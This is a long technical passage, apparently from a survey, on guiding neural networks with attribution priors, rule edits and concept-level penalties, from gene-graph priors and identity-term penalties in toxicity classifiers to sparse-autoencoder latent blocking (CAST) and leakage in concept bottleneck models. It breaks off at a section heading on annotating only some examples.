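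The experiment used gene expression from 218 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and the response of their tumour cells to 145 drugs. A network with two hidden layers took a patient's gene expression and the name of a drug, and predicted the concentration needed to kill half of the cells. No patient appeared in both the training and the test data. Erion and colleagues first trained the network normally, then trained it for five more passes through the data, alternating between the task loss and the graph penalty.

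Over ten retrainings, the penalised network explained significantly more of the variation in drug response than the ordinary one ($p = 0.002$). In control experiments, five extra passes without the penalty made no significant difference, and neither did a randomised graph with the same number of links. Applying the same penalty to input gradients also did not significantly improve on the ordinary network. The improvement therefore seems to depend on both the graph's biological content and the explainer.

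The explanations changed too. The most important genes in the penalised network were enriched for more than 150 known biological pathways, several of them related to leukaemia, compared with two for the ordinary network. This is weaker evidence than the predictions, because a penalty that spreads importance among interacting genes will tend to highlight whole pathways whether or not the network has learned better biology. Erion and colleagues say they expected the result.

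### Priors on sparsity

A hospital may want a model that needs only a few laboratory tests, without caring which ones. Erion and colleagues express this preference with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. For $p$ features, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lvert \bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j \rvert}{2p\sum_{i}\bar\phi_i}$$

and the penalty is $-2G$, so training favours an unequal distribution of importance. Applied to the three genes, the sparsity prior and the graph prior have opposite preferences:

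| Average attributions in the chain | Graph penalty | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 1.2, 0, 0 | 1.44 | 0.67 |

The Gini coefficient depends only on proportions, so the network cannot satisfy this prior by shrinking all attributions together. It can lower the graph penalty this way, because halving every attribution divides that penalty by four. Erion and colleagues had the same problem with their smoothness penalty for images, because a network could scale its attributions down almost to zero without changing its predictions. They solved it by dividing each heat map by its standard deviation before computing the penalty.

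The researchers tested the sparsity prior on a health survey of 13,000 people, using 35 measurements, such as age, blood tests and vital signs, to predict whether a person would be alive ten years later. They used data from only 100 people to train each network and 100 to validate it, and repeated the experiment with 200 random samples. The prior produced more accurate and sparser networks than the common penalties on weights or penalties on gradients ($p < 0.0001$ in every comparison).

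Penalties on weights are the older way to get a sparse network. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, often only those in the first layer. This total is an imperfect measure of sparsity. It is 1 for a model with a weight of 1 on a single feature, but only 0.5 for a model with a weight of 0.005 on each of 100 features. Group penalties treat all the weights that leave one input feature as a unit:

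$$\Omega_{\text{group}} = \sum_{j} \lVert w_j \rVert_2$$

where $w_j$ contains the first-layer weights of feature $j$. They push the whole group towards zero together, so that the network drops the feature.

If every weight leaving a feature is exactly zero, the feature cannot influence the model's prediction on any input. Small weights do not guarantee even a small effect, because later layers can amplify the signal. In a linear network, a first-layer weight of 0.01 followed by a weight of 200 has the same effect as a single weight of 2. Penalties on attributions give no guarantee comparable to that of exact zeros, because attributions describe the model only on the examples and paths that the explainer samples.

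### What an average can hide

Absolute values prevent the cancellation seen earlier with signed averages, but a rare shortcut can still disappear into the average. Suppose a metal token on an X-ray has an attribution of size $s$ in a fraction $r$ of the scans and 0 in the rest. Its average importance is $rs$. If the target is zero, the two kinds of squared penalty are

$$\text{on the average: } r^2s^2 \qquad\qquad \text{per example: } rs^2$$

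With $r = 0.01$ and $s = 5$, the first is 0.0025 and the second is 0.25. The penalty on the average is $r$ times the other penalty, and its slope with respect to $s$ is smaller by the same factor. A developer could compensate with a weight 100 times larger, but that weight would also apply to every common feature in the same penalty.

An average also does not show whether a feature matters in the right cases. Suppose a blood test should matter only for patients over 60, who make up half of the data. A model that gives the test an importance of 2 for older patients and 0 for younger ones has an average of 1. A model that does the reverse has the same average, so it receives the same penalty.

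With expected gradients, the examples and the references come from the same sample, so the choice of sample affects both. If every scan in the sample comes from one hospital and has the same token in the same place, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for those pixels in every pair. The token's attribution is then zero even if removing the token would change the network's output.

### The same target in every comment

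Companies use toxicity classifiers to find abusive comments, and such classifiers often treat the names of minority groups as signs of abuse. In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. It gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. Integrated gradients attributed most of the first score to the word "gay".

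Their remedy was to list the identity terms and require an attribution of zero for each. For one comment with words $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{prior}} = \sum_{i:\,x_i \in I} (a_i - k)^2$$

where $I$ is the list, $a_i$ the attribution of word $i$ and $k$ the target. Words outside the list cost nothing. Gao and colleagues classify this method as global supervision through aggregated attributions, but the formula contains no average over comments. The list and the target hold for the whole dataset, while the penalty acts on each comment separately. It is therefore a global statement that Liu and Avci enforce locally.

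Gao and colleagues name only one other example of aggregated supervision, the work by Erion and colleagues. It does not fit the class either, because its graph and sparsity priors use average attributions but have no target for any feature. Neither work tests a loss that compares an average attribution with a target, so their results are not evidence for such a loss.

Liu and Avci trained on about 96,000 comments, roughly 10% of them toxic. They measured accuracy on real comments and fairness on artificial ones, made by inserting different identity terms into templates such as "I am ..." and "I hate ...". The false-positive gap in the table is the difference between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate, summed over all the terms. The false-negative gap is the same sum for false-negative rates, which measure how often the classifier misses toxic sentences.

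| Training method | Accuracy | F1 | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.5% | 0.728 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Extra weight on comments with identity terms | 95.7% | 0.739 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| One token in place of all identity terms | 93.9% | 0.607 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | 95.8% | 0.752 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Penalty added after ordinary training | 95.5% | 0.720 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

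The penalty nearly closed both gaps without lowering accuracy. Replacing all the terms with one token necessarily closed the gaps completely, but the classifier lost information it needed to classify real comments.

The templates are a favourable test for this method because the sentences within each one differ only in the words that the penalty neutralises. The changes were smaller among real comments containing identity terms, where false positives fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of these comments and false negatives rose from 5.7% to 5.8%. Training with the penalty took 30 minutes instead of one, or six with a coarser approximation of the integral.

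Liu and Avci acknowledge that the classifier now ignores identity terms even when someone uses one as an insult. The target is zero in every comment, and a word list can't encode such exceptions.

They also tried the opposite target, requiring an attribution of 1 for each word on a list of toxic terms. This helped a good deal when the classifier had only 1% or 5% of the training data. It helped less with more data, because the ordinary network then learned the words on its own. With very little data, however, a simple rule that flags any comment containing a listed word did better than either network.

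A shared target of 1 is also impossible to meet in many comments. The attributions add up to the difference between two probabilities, which is at most 1. If two listed words in a comment both have an attribution of 1, the attributions of the other words must add up to −1 or less. The penalty then pushes the network to treat harmless words as evidence against toxicity.

### Learning the prior from descriptions of features

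Nobody can set a target by hand for each of 12,000 genes. There is, however, a good deal of information about the genes themselves, such as how often they mutate in a disease or how many other genes they interact with. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, call such descriptions meta-features and train a second network to predict importance from them. If $m_i$ is the description of feature $i$, the second network $g$ returns a target $g(m_i)$, and training minimises

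$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell} L\big(f(x^{\ell}), y^{\ell}\big) + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \big\lvert \phi_i^{\ell} - g(m_i) \big\rvert$$

The two networks learn in turns:

1. With $g$ fixed, the prediction network $f$ takes one step to reduce its errors and bring its attributions closer to the targets.
2. With $f$ fixed, $g$ takes one step to bring the targets closer to the attributions.

Suppose the attributions of two highly connected genes rise because they help predict the outcome. The second network learns that highly connected genes matter and raises the target for all of them, including those for which the patient data alone are too sparse to show an effect. The procedure fails if either network changes too quickly.

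The first test used 200 training examples in which two features determined the class and up to 1,000 others were random noise. Each feature was described by its mean and standard deviation. Guided networks performed far better than unguided ones as the number of noise features grew. But the noise features all came from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the descriptions almost revealed which features were noise.

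The other two tests used real gene expression data. One predicted levels of amyloid-β, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, from the expression of 12,326 genes in 1,742 samples. The other predicted how the tumour cells of 217 leukaemia patients would respond to the drug dasatinib. The table gives the mean squared error and its standard error over five splits of the data.

| Model | Alzheimer's marker | Drug response |
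|---|---|---|
| Network without guidance | 0.78 ± 0.15 | 0.94 ± 0.11 |
| Network with an L1 penalty on weights | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.84 ± 0.07 |
| Network with gene descriptions as extra inputs | 1.06 ± 0.24 | 1.16 ± 0.12 |
| Learned prior, random descriptions | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.92 ± 0.08 |
| Learned prior, real descriptions | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.79 ± 0.07 |

Real descriptions gave the lowest error in both tests, and replacing them with random ones removed most or all of the gain. But the error was only 0.07 and 0.05 lower than with a simple L1 penalty, and the standard errors over five splits are at least that large. Some of this uncertainty comes from differences between splits that affect every method, so we can't tell from the table alone whether the advantage is real.

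The second network also lets people inspect the prior. In the leukaemia test, a gene's connections to other genes contributed most to high predicted importance, and mutation frequency mattered for a few genes. Both findings agree with earlier research. But the second network learns from the prediction network's attributions, and the only human input is the choice of descriptions. If the prediction network relies on a shortcut, the second network can learn that features of this kind are important and reinforce the mistake. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) notes that small language models can inherit biases in a similar way when their target attributions come from a model already trained on the same data.

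Like Liu and Avci, Weinberger and colleagues apply a shared target to the attributions of each example. They consider this reasonable when a feature's importance in single cases is related to its importance overall. They expect this in biomedical tables, where a column always refers to the same gene, but not in image classification, where a pixel can show the object in one picture and the background in the next. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) instead gives each example its own prior and treats that prior as weak and possibly incomplete guidance.

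Even for genes, the attributions can only approximately match a nonzero target. The experiments use expected gradients, whose signed values average zero over the dataset, so a gene cannot have the same nonzero attribution in every patient. The formula would suit its stated purpose better if it compared the target with the absolute value of each attribution.

### Editing rules that imitate the model

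People find it easier to correct a rule than a list of 12,000 importances. To get rules from a complex model, the developer collects its predictions on many inputs, fits a surrogate (a short set of rules or a small decision tree) to them, and shows the surrogate to an expert. For a loan model, one rule might be "approve if salary is above 50,000 and age is above 26". The expert can change the age, delete the age condition or add another condition. A single edit covers every applicant to whom the rule applies, and its intended effect is easier to predict than that of a new importance value.

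*User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (2022) applies an expert's rule edits without retraining the model, through a layer of corrections on top of it. The system stores the old and the new rule together with a transformation between them. When a new case falls under an edited rule, the system transforms the case and passes the altered version to the original model. If the expert has raised the minimum age from 26 to 30, the system could present a 28-year-old applicant to the model as someone under 26. The edit takes effect immediately. The rules don't have to describe everything the model does, because the model still decides all other cases.

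According to Teso and colleagues, this works as a "band-aid", but results get worse when the expert's wishes differ too much from what the model has learned. FROTE instead puts the edits into the training data and can handle larger changes. Both approaches need a way to resolve conflicts, for example when one expert sets the minimum age to 25 and another to 30.

The value of an edit depends on how well the rules imitate the model. To cover more of the model's behaviour, a surrogate needs more rules for narrower groups of cases, which makes it harder to read. Suppose a short set of rules agrees with a model on 97% of X-rays, and the model misuses a metal token on 2% of them. The rules could leave out the token and still reach 97% agreement, in which case the expert would not see the fault.

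A surrogate tree that matches all of a network's predictions can still misrepresent which features the network uses. Suppose two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the training data, and the network uses only $x_2$, the shortcut. A tree that splits on $x_1$ reproduces all of the network's predictions on these data, and an expert who reads the tree will conclude that the network uses the right feature. Shortcuts are by definition correlated with legitimate evidence, so this problem is likely to arise where guidance is most needed. Testing the surrogate on inputs where the two features differ would expose the mistake, but someone has to think of running that test.

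### Training a network that small trees can imitate

Developers can train a network so that a simple surrogate will fit it, rather than fitting a surrogate to a finished network. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) call this tree regularisation in *Beyond Sparsity*. They want a person to be able to work through the steps behind a prediction quickly. They measure the effort by average path length, which is the average number of yes-or-no decisions per prediction in a tree that imitates the network. If half of the patients reach an answer after one decision and half after three, the average path length is 2.

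Fitting a tree involves discrete choices, so the path length has no useful derivative with respect to the network's parameters. Wu and colleagues get around this with a second, small network that estimates it:

1. At various points in training, fit a decision tree to the main network's current predictions and record its average path length.
2. Train the small network to predict this length directly from the parameters of the main network.
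3. Add the predicted length, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the main network's loss. The small network is differentiable, so training can now lower the estimate by ordinary gradient descent.
4. Repeat the first two steps as the parameters change, because old measurements soon become misleading.

Each measurement provides only one training example for the small network, which takes thousands of parameters as input. Wu and colleagues therefore added measurements from random parameters and from separate training runs. With these additions, the method worked for networks with hundreds of units. Networks with more parameters would make the estimate harder because the small network would have more inputs.

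They tested tree regularisation on 500 points in a square, divided into two classes by a parabola, and mislabelled some points near the curve to encourage overfitting. L1 and L2 penalties on the weights did not, at any strength, produce a network that was both accurate and easy to imitate with a small decision tree. Strong penalties gave a straight boundary that fitted poorly. Tree regularisation gave a boundary of horizontal and vertical steps, which a tree can reproduce with few decisions. In tests on speech recognition and on the treatment of sepsis and HIV, the regularised networks were also more accurate than decision trees trained directly on the data.

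The penalty measures how long the tree's paths are, not how often the tree disagrees with the network. Pruning may have shortened the tree by removing branches needed for difficult cases, so developers have to check the agreement separately. The penalty also does not distinguish good evidence from bad. In a version of Decoy MNIST with two digit classes, a tree could separate the classes with a single decision about the shade of the square, but would need many decisions to separate them by the digits' strokes. Tree regularisation would then favour the shortcut. Its advantage is that an expert who reads the tree may notice the square and use another method to remove the shortcut.

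For some tasks, no single small tree is good enough. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) lets experts divide the inputs into regions, then penalises the complexity of a separate tree in each one. In intensive care, for example, doctors do not expect the same treatment rules to apply to surgical and non-surgical patients. With separate trees, a measurement can matter for one group but not the other, which a single importance value for the whole dataset cannot express. The experts set the boundaries between regions, and the network learns the rules within them.

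## How does guidance work on concepts rather than input features?

The instruction "do not use colour" applies to every image, but a pixel mask cannot express it. To enforce it, a developer has to find where the model represents colour separately from shape and apply the guidance there.

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) illustrates the problem with a version of MNIST in which each digit has its own colour in the training images but not in the test images. A small convolutional network scored 100% on the training images and 23% on the test images. It classified a 0 in the colour of the training 9s as a 9. The Grad-CAM map for this mistake covered the digit itself, so an annotator checking the map would have found nothing to correct.

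### Correcting a table of objects

Stammer and colleagues address this problem with a model that has two modules. The concept module turns an image into a table with one row for each object and columns for its shape, size, colour, material and position. The reasoning module predicts the image's class from this table. Integrated gradients then attribute the prediction to entries such as "object 3 is grey" instead of to pixels.

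The user gives feedback as a rule about these entries. A rule can cover one image, all images of a class or the whole dataset. A program converts it into a mask over the table of each image it covers. For "never use grey", the mask is 1 for the grey entry in every row and 0 elsewhere. Training can then use the right-for-the-right-reasons penalty, with table entries in place of pixels. If the user instead specifies which entries should matter, the loss is the squared difference between the attributions and the mask.

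To test this, Stammer and colleagues created CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with several objects. In the version with three classes, the first class contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is grey in the training and validation images but has a random colour in the test images. The second class contains a small sphere and a small metal cube. The sphere is always metal in the training and validation images, but not always in the test images. The third class has no such shortcut. A larger version has seven classes, four of them with shortcuts.

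| Model and feedback | Test accuracy, 3 classes | Test accuracy, 7 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, no feedback | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Convolutional network, masks over the relevant objects | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Two-module model, no feedback | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Two-module model, rules | 91.3% | 95.0% |

All four models scored at least 96% on validation images, which contain the same shortcuts as the training images. With three classes, the masks moved the network's heat maps onto the right objects but hardly changed its accuracy. This is consistent with the network using the colour of the right cube.

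However, the rules in this test were unusually informative. Simulated users supplied the complete definition of each class, and anyone who knew those definitions could write a short program to classify the tables directly. A second test is more realistic because the only feedback was the rule against grey. Accuracy on the first class rose from about 53% to 84%, but the average over all three classes rose only from about 82% to 83%. Since the classes are equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%.

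### A concept as a direction

Most networks compute activations, lists of numbers with one number per neuron, rather than a table of objects, and a concept may be spread over many neurons. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, therefore represent a concept as a direction in the space of activations, following Kim and colleagues (2018). A developer labels images as with or without the concept, records their activations $a(x)$ at one layer, and computes the direction $h$ that leads from one group to the other. The developer doesn't have to mark where the concept is in each image, so this also works for a colour cast or a change in brightness.

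Let $\tilde f$ be the part of the network after that layer. The gradient of $\tilde f$ with respect to the activations, multiplied by $h$, is the rate at which the output changes as the concept becomes stronger. The penalty is the square of this rate:

$$L(x) = \big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x))\cdot h\big)^2$$

Suppose the layer has two neurons and the rest of the network computes $3a_1 + a_2$. In one shortcut that Dreyer and colleagues studied, networks used a collar as a sign that a person's hair is not blonde. Let the direction for "collar" be $h = (0.6, 0.8)$. Moving the activations one unit along $h$ changes the output by $3\times0.6 + 1\times0.8 = 2.6$, so the penalty is $2.6^2 = 6.76$. Gradient descent on the penalty alone would change the weights from $(3, 1)$ to $(1.44, -1.08)$, whose dot product with $h$ is $0.864 - 0.864 = 0$. A change along $h$ would then no longer affect the output,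 although both neurons still would.

The direction is only valid for the layers that produced it, so Dreyer and colleagues freeze those layers and train the rest. They can also restrict the penalty to one class. In one experiment, a timestamp was a shortcut for "tench", a kind of fish, but similar features were legitimate evidence for "digital clock". Penalising only the "tench" output preserved accuracy on clocks and related classes, whereas methods that changed the activations for all classes reduced it.

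The table shows their results for one of three network architectures. In the first three tests, they added the shortcut to the training images of one class and to every image in the biased test set, but the collars were already in the photographs.

| Task and shortcut | No guidance | Input-gradient penalty | Concept penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays; extra brightness | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.7% |
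| Type of skin lesion; message hidden in the pixel values | 34.9% | 42.8% | 57.0% |
| Object in a photograph; timestamp | 43.5% | 49.6% | 62.6% |
| Blonde hair; collar | 82.8% | 91.2% | 92.6% |

The first two rows compare the concept penalty with an input-gradient penalty that had no useful information. Brightness affects the entire image, so the mask covered all of it, and the input-gradient penalty discouraged the network from using the bones as strongly as it discouraged using the brightness. When the shortcut was a collar, which has a definite location, the two penalties did about equally well. On images without the shortcut, the concept penalty lowered this network's accuracy by at most 2 points, but it lowered another architecture's accuracy on skin lesions from 84.2% to 78.7%.

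All of these tests used one $h$ for every image, while the gradient in the penalty differed from image to image. The person therefore makes one global judgement, and training enforces it locally, on every prediction. This also helps with shortcuts whose position varies, such as the metal token in the pneumonia X-rays. If the frozen layers represent the token in roughly the same way wherever it appears, nobody has to find it in each scan.

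### Blocking concepts in language models

Researchers have recently applied the same idea to language models, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands, plus an error. The autoencoder learns these directions, also called latents, from large amounts of text, so people don't choose the concepts beforehand. They have to work out what each latent represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

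Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes unwanted concepts from a model's activations while the model learns a new task. The method ablates a direction $h$ of length 1 by replacing each activation $a$ with $a - (a\cdot h)h$. In the two-neuron example, the activation $(2, 1)$ has a component of 2 along $h$, and ablation turns it into $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has a component of 0 along $h$. Later layers don't receive the removed component, so they have to learn the task without it. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) gives gender bias as an example of what the method suppresses, and *BLOCK-EM* (2026) lists it among the methods that constrain a model's internal representations during training.

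A small, separate experiment in *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) suggests that the timing of the blocking matters. Setting four latents to zero while a trained model generated text left the rate of an unwanted behaviour at 88%. Setting the identified latents to zero during fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability. The paper attributes the difference to other pathways compensating for the missing latents in the trained model. But fine-tuning could presumably have used those pathways too, so this doesn't fully explain the difference.

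Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the data instead of the model's mistakes. Developers often train language models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where people or another model preferred one of the two. Bhalla and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that are significantly more common in the preferred responses, and a user decides which of them the model should not learn. One way to block a concept is to subtract a multiple of its score from the reward. Suppose a cheerful answer has a reward of 2 and a cheerfulness score of 1, while a plain answer has a reward of 1.5 and a cheerfulness score of 0. Subtracting half the cheerfulness score gives both answers a reward of 1.5, so training no longer favours cheerfulness.

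Bhalla and colleagues also tried three other methods: removing the relevant data, asking for the trait in the training prompt, and strengthening the concept in the activations during training. The last has a similar purpose to ablation, though it seems to do the opposite. If the added activation already makes the model cheerful, training doesn't need to change the weights to match the cheerful answers. They tested all four methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, after rewriting 5% of the training data to teach it traits such as overconfidence. The methods substantially reduced most of the planted traits, although removing individual words or word fragments was less reliable for traits that affect a whole response.

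### CAST and its control

Mu and Chen use their method, Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning (CAST), to predict from a hospital discharge note whether a patient will die within 30 days. They worry that models learn from templates, separators and other features that reflect how a hospital keeps records rather than how ill the patient is. Their data contain 49,832 notes, about 1,830 of them for patients who died.

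The method has four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on 200,000 clinical notes. The standard version has 8,192 latents, of which 64 are active for each word or word fragment.
2. Show a general-purpose language model the ten passages that activate each latent most strongly, and have it describe the latent, assign a category and judge whether it relates to mortality.
3. Repeat this judgement three times. Block a latent only if all three runs classify it as an artefact of formatting or of the removal of patients' names, and as unrelated to mortality.
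4. Fine-tune the layers above the autoencoder while subtracting the blocked latents from every activation.

If $z_j$ is the strength of latent $j$ and $d_j$ its direction, the subtraction is

$$\tilde a = a - \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{blocked}} z_j d_j$$

The finished model keeps this subtraction when it makes predictions. No clinician judged the latents. The three runs came from the same language model, so their agreement shows that its judgements are consistent, but all three could be wrong in the same way.

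The table shows results for one of the two clinical text models, with the autoencoder near the top of the network. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

| Training method | F1, threshold of 0.5 | F1, best threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.260 | 0.294 | 0.832 |
| Deleting the artefacts from the text | 0.247 | 0.300 | 0.855 |
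| CAST | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.858 |

Deleting the artefacts from the notes before training did nearly as well as CAST on two of the three measures, although it was less consistent in other settings. Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning in eight combinations of text model, layer and autoencoder. The gain in F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 was significant in five, and the gain in AUROC in four. When they chose the best threshold for each model, none of the F1 gains was significant. Much of the improvement at the fixed threshold may therefore come from probabilities that suit that threshold better, rather than from better separation of the two groups of patients.

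The control experiment blocked equal numbers of artefact latents and mortality-related latents. Blocking the artefact latents gave better predictions than ordinary fine-tuning, while blocking the mortality-related latents made predictions worse. The language model's labels therefore distinguish useful latents from less useful ones, and the benefit doesn't come simply from inserting an autoencoder and removing some latents. But the experiment didn't test blocking randomly chosen latents, so it can't show whether artefacts are better targets than other latents the task doesn't need.

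All the notes, including an older set used for a further test, come from one hospital, so a formatting shortcut that predicts death in the training notes should often work in the test notes too. Blocking it should then lower accuracy. The gains may therefore mean the blocked latents mostly added noise. Testing whether CAST removes shortcuts that fail elsewhere would require notes from other hospitals.

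### When a direction mixes concepts

In the two-neuron example, suppose a useful concept such as hair texture has the direction $(1, 0)$. Strengthening it by one unit changed the output by 3 before the penalty on the collar, but only by 1.44 afterward, because the two directions overlap. The task loss can restore the effect of hair texture. With weights of $(4, -3)$, for example, the collar still has no effect, and one unit of hair texture changes the output by 4. But if both concepts have the same direction, removing the effect of one also removes the effect of the other. Dreyer and colleagues cite the fact that concepts can be entangled in this way as a reason to expect some loss of accuracy on clean images.

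The computed direction can also be wrong. Suppose a shortcut adds 1 to the first neuron and nothing to the second, and both neurons share the same random noise. The difference $a_1 - a_2$ cancels the noise and separates images with the shortcut from images without it, so training a classifier to detect the shortcut would give the direction $(1, -1)$. If the model's output is $a_1 + a_2$, moving in that direction doesn't change it, so the penalty is zero even though adding the shortcut raises the output by 1.

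Dreyer and colleagues therefore compute $h$ from how strongly each neuron varies with the concept label, which gives the correct direction $(1, 0)$ in this example. In their tests on one architecture, these directions had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average change that the shortcut actually caused, compared with less than 0.6 for directions from classifiers and regressions. They could measure this because they had added the shortcuts themselves. With a natural shortcut such as the collar, the true direction is usually unknown, and the computed direction may not be close to it even if a heat map highlights the right object.

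Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate concepts that share neurons, but their latents can still be hard to name. Mu and Chen's main results include a latent called "COPD exacerbation", a worsening of chronic lung disease, which pushes predictions towards death. Their appendix describes the same latent more broadly, as worsening or new symptoms, and gives an example that mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage. This looks more like a standard instruction about when to call a doctor than evidence of lung disease. If so, the latent could be another feature of the template, and the method kept it because the language model's description sounded clinical.

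The autoencoder also fails to reconstruct part of each activation. CAST passes this part on unchanged to preserve clinical information, but this also preserves any trace of an artefact in it.

### Information hidden in concept scores

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the input and then predicts the label from that list alone, much like Stammer and colleagues' two modules. If the list has no entry for a shortcut, the label shouldn't be able to depend on it. But the concept predictor usually passes on probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez show in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* how these probabilities can carry additional information.

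One example is a classifier of cats and dogs with only two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so the concepts cannot distinguish them. But the concept predictor could give a cat 0.95 for fur and 0.93 for tail, and a dog 0.93 for fur and 0.95 for tail. These predictions are still correct for both animals, and the label predictor can identify the species by checking which number is larger. This is called leakage, and training the two predictors together encourages it because tiny errors in the concepts make the label much easier to predict.

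Havasi and colleagues measured the effect on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour:

| Model | All concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, concepts and label weighted equally | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Probabilities, concepts given 1% of the label's weight | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Yes-or-no concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes-or-no concepts, each predicted from the previous ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

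The first column counts a bird as correct only if all 112 concepts are right, so a model can score 0.1% and still get most individual concepts right. But the model in the second row clearly doesn't name the species by first getting the concepts right. When Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their true values, the jointly trained models became less accurate, because the corrections erased the hidden information.

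Concept-level guidance can fail without raising the penalty when information about one concept leaks into the score for another. If a concept module gives grey cubes a slightly lower "cube" score than other cubes, the reasoning module can detect grey from the shape column. Its attribution to colour is then zero, which satisfies the rule "never use grey" even though it still uses grey. Stammer and colleagues largely avoided this by converting the shape, size and colour scores to yes-or-no values before passing them to the reasoning module.

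Yes-or-no concepts can lower accuracy if the list is incomplete or if the model predicts each concept separately. Predicting them in sequence solves the second problem, since the model can learn, for example, that an animal with fur doesn't have scales. For incomplete lists, Havasi and colleagues add a side-channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts that the model learns from the data. They measure how much of the relevant information the named concepts contain with

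$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, $y$ is the label, $c$ the named concepts and $x$ the input. If $C = 1$, the input adds nothing to what the concepts already reveal about the label.

A low value doesn't show whether the missing information is legitimate. If the training data contains a shortcut, the side-channel could learn it, and a rule about the named concepts would not affect the side-channel. Havasi and colleagues' model can average over the unnamed concepts so that only the named ones affect its prediction, but it then also loses any legitimate evidence in the side-channel.

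## How much human effort does each kind need, and has one proved better?

Local guidance takes more effort as the number of examples grows, because somebody has to mark each one. The effort for global guidance depends on how many features, words or rules a person has to judge, so it stays much the same if the dataset doubles.

### A count for 10,000 examples

In *XMD*, Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022) timed two graduate students who annotated 50 texts in two ways. Marking the important words from scratch took about 110 seconds per text, and correcting a trained model's highlights took about 60 seconds. The table assumes these times hold for 10,000 texts. The times for features, single words and rules are guesses, chosen only to show the scale.

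| What a person supplies | Judgements | Assumed time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word mask for every text | 10,000 | 110 s | 306 hours |
| Corrections to the model's explanation of every text | 10,000 | 60 s | 167 hours |
| The same corrections for a fifth of the texts | 2,000 | 60 s | 33 hours |
| One importance value for each of 12,000 features | 12,000 | 10 s | 33 hours |
| A decision on each of 500 important words | 500 | 10 s | 1.4 hours |
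| A check of 30 rules | 30 | 120 s | 1 hour |

On these assumptions, a word list or a set of rules takes less than a hundredth of the time needed to correct every text. But some global statements also take a long time. At ten seconds per gene, setting a value for each of 12,000 genes takes as long as correcting 2,000 texts, and few biologists could work that fast.

The time per judgement also depends on what the features are. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* that most people can name words that suggest a text is about baseball, but would struggle to rank the columns in a table of job candidates. According to their summary of earlier studies, feedback on features takes fewer actions than labelling examples to reach a similar result, but findings are mixed on whether it makes the model more accurate.

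### What each interface captures

XMD, an open-source tool for correcting text classifiers, collects both kinds of feedback. Lee and colleagues illustrate it with a hate speech classifier that treats the word "muslims" as evidence of hate.

The local interface shows correctly classified training texts one at a time, each with its label and the words that contributed most to the prediction. Clicking on "muslims" and choosing "remove" sets the word's target attribution in that text to 0, while choosing "add" sets it to 1. The correction can depend on context, but it does not apply to the same word in other texts.

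The global interface lists the words in the training data by their average importance. Clicking on a word brings up all the texts that contain it, and "remove" sets its target to 0 in all of them. If the word is common, one click replaces hundreds of local corrections. However, the user can't keep the word as evidence in some texts and remove it in others, a limit Liu and Avci also accepted for identity terms.

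XMD uses the same loss on each text's attributions to train on both kinds of feedback, so its "global" feedback is a general statement enforced one text at a time.

Lee and colleagues tested the two interfaces on different tasks, with simulated feedback. For local feedback, they used existing word masks for film reviews. Accuracy rose from 82.0% to 94.5% on film reviews from another source, and from 89.0% to as much as 94.4% on restaurant reviews. For global feedback, they penalized a hate speech classifier for relying on a list of group names. Applying the penalty to texts that the model had misclassified raised accuracy on two other hate speech datasets, from 64.5% to 67.9% and from 67.2% to 70.3%, but lowered it on a third from 88.2% to 86.3%.

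The gains from local feedback are larger, but that doesn't show that local feedback is better. The masks marked the evidence for each review's label, while the list only contained some words to ignore, and the unguided classifiers may have differed in how much they could improve.

### Annotating only some examples

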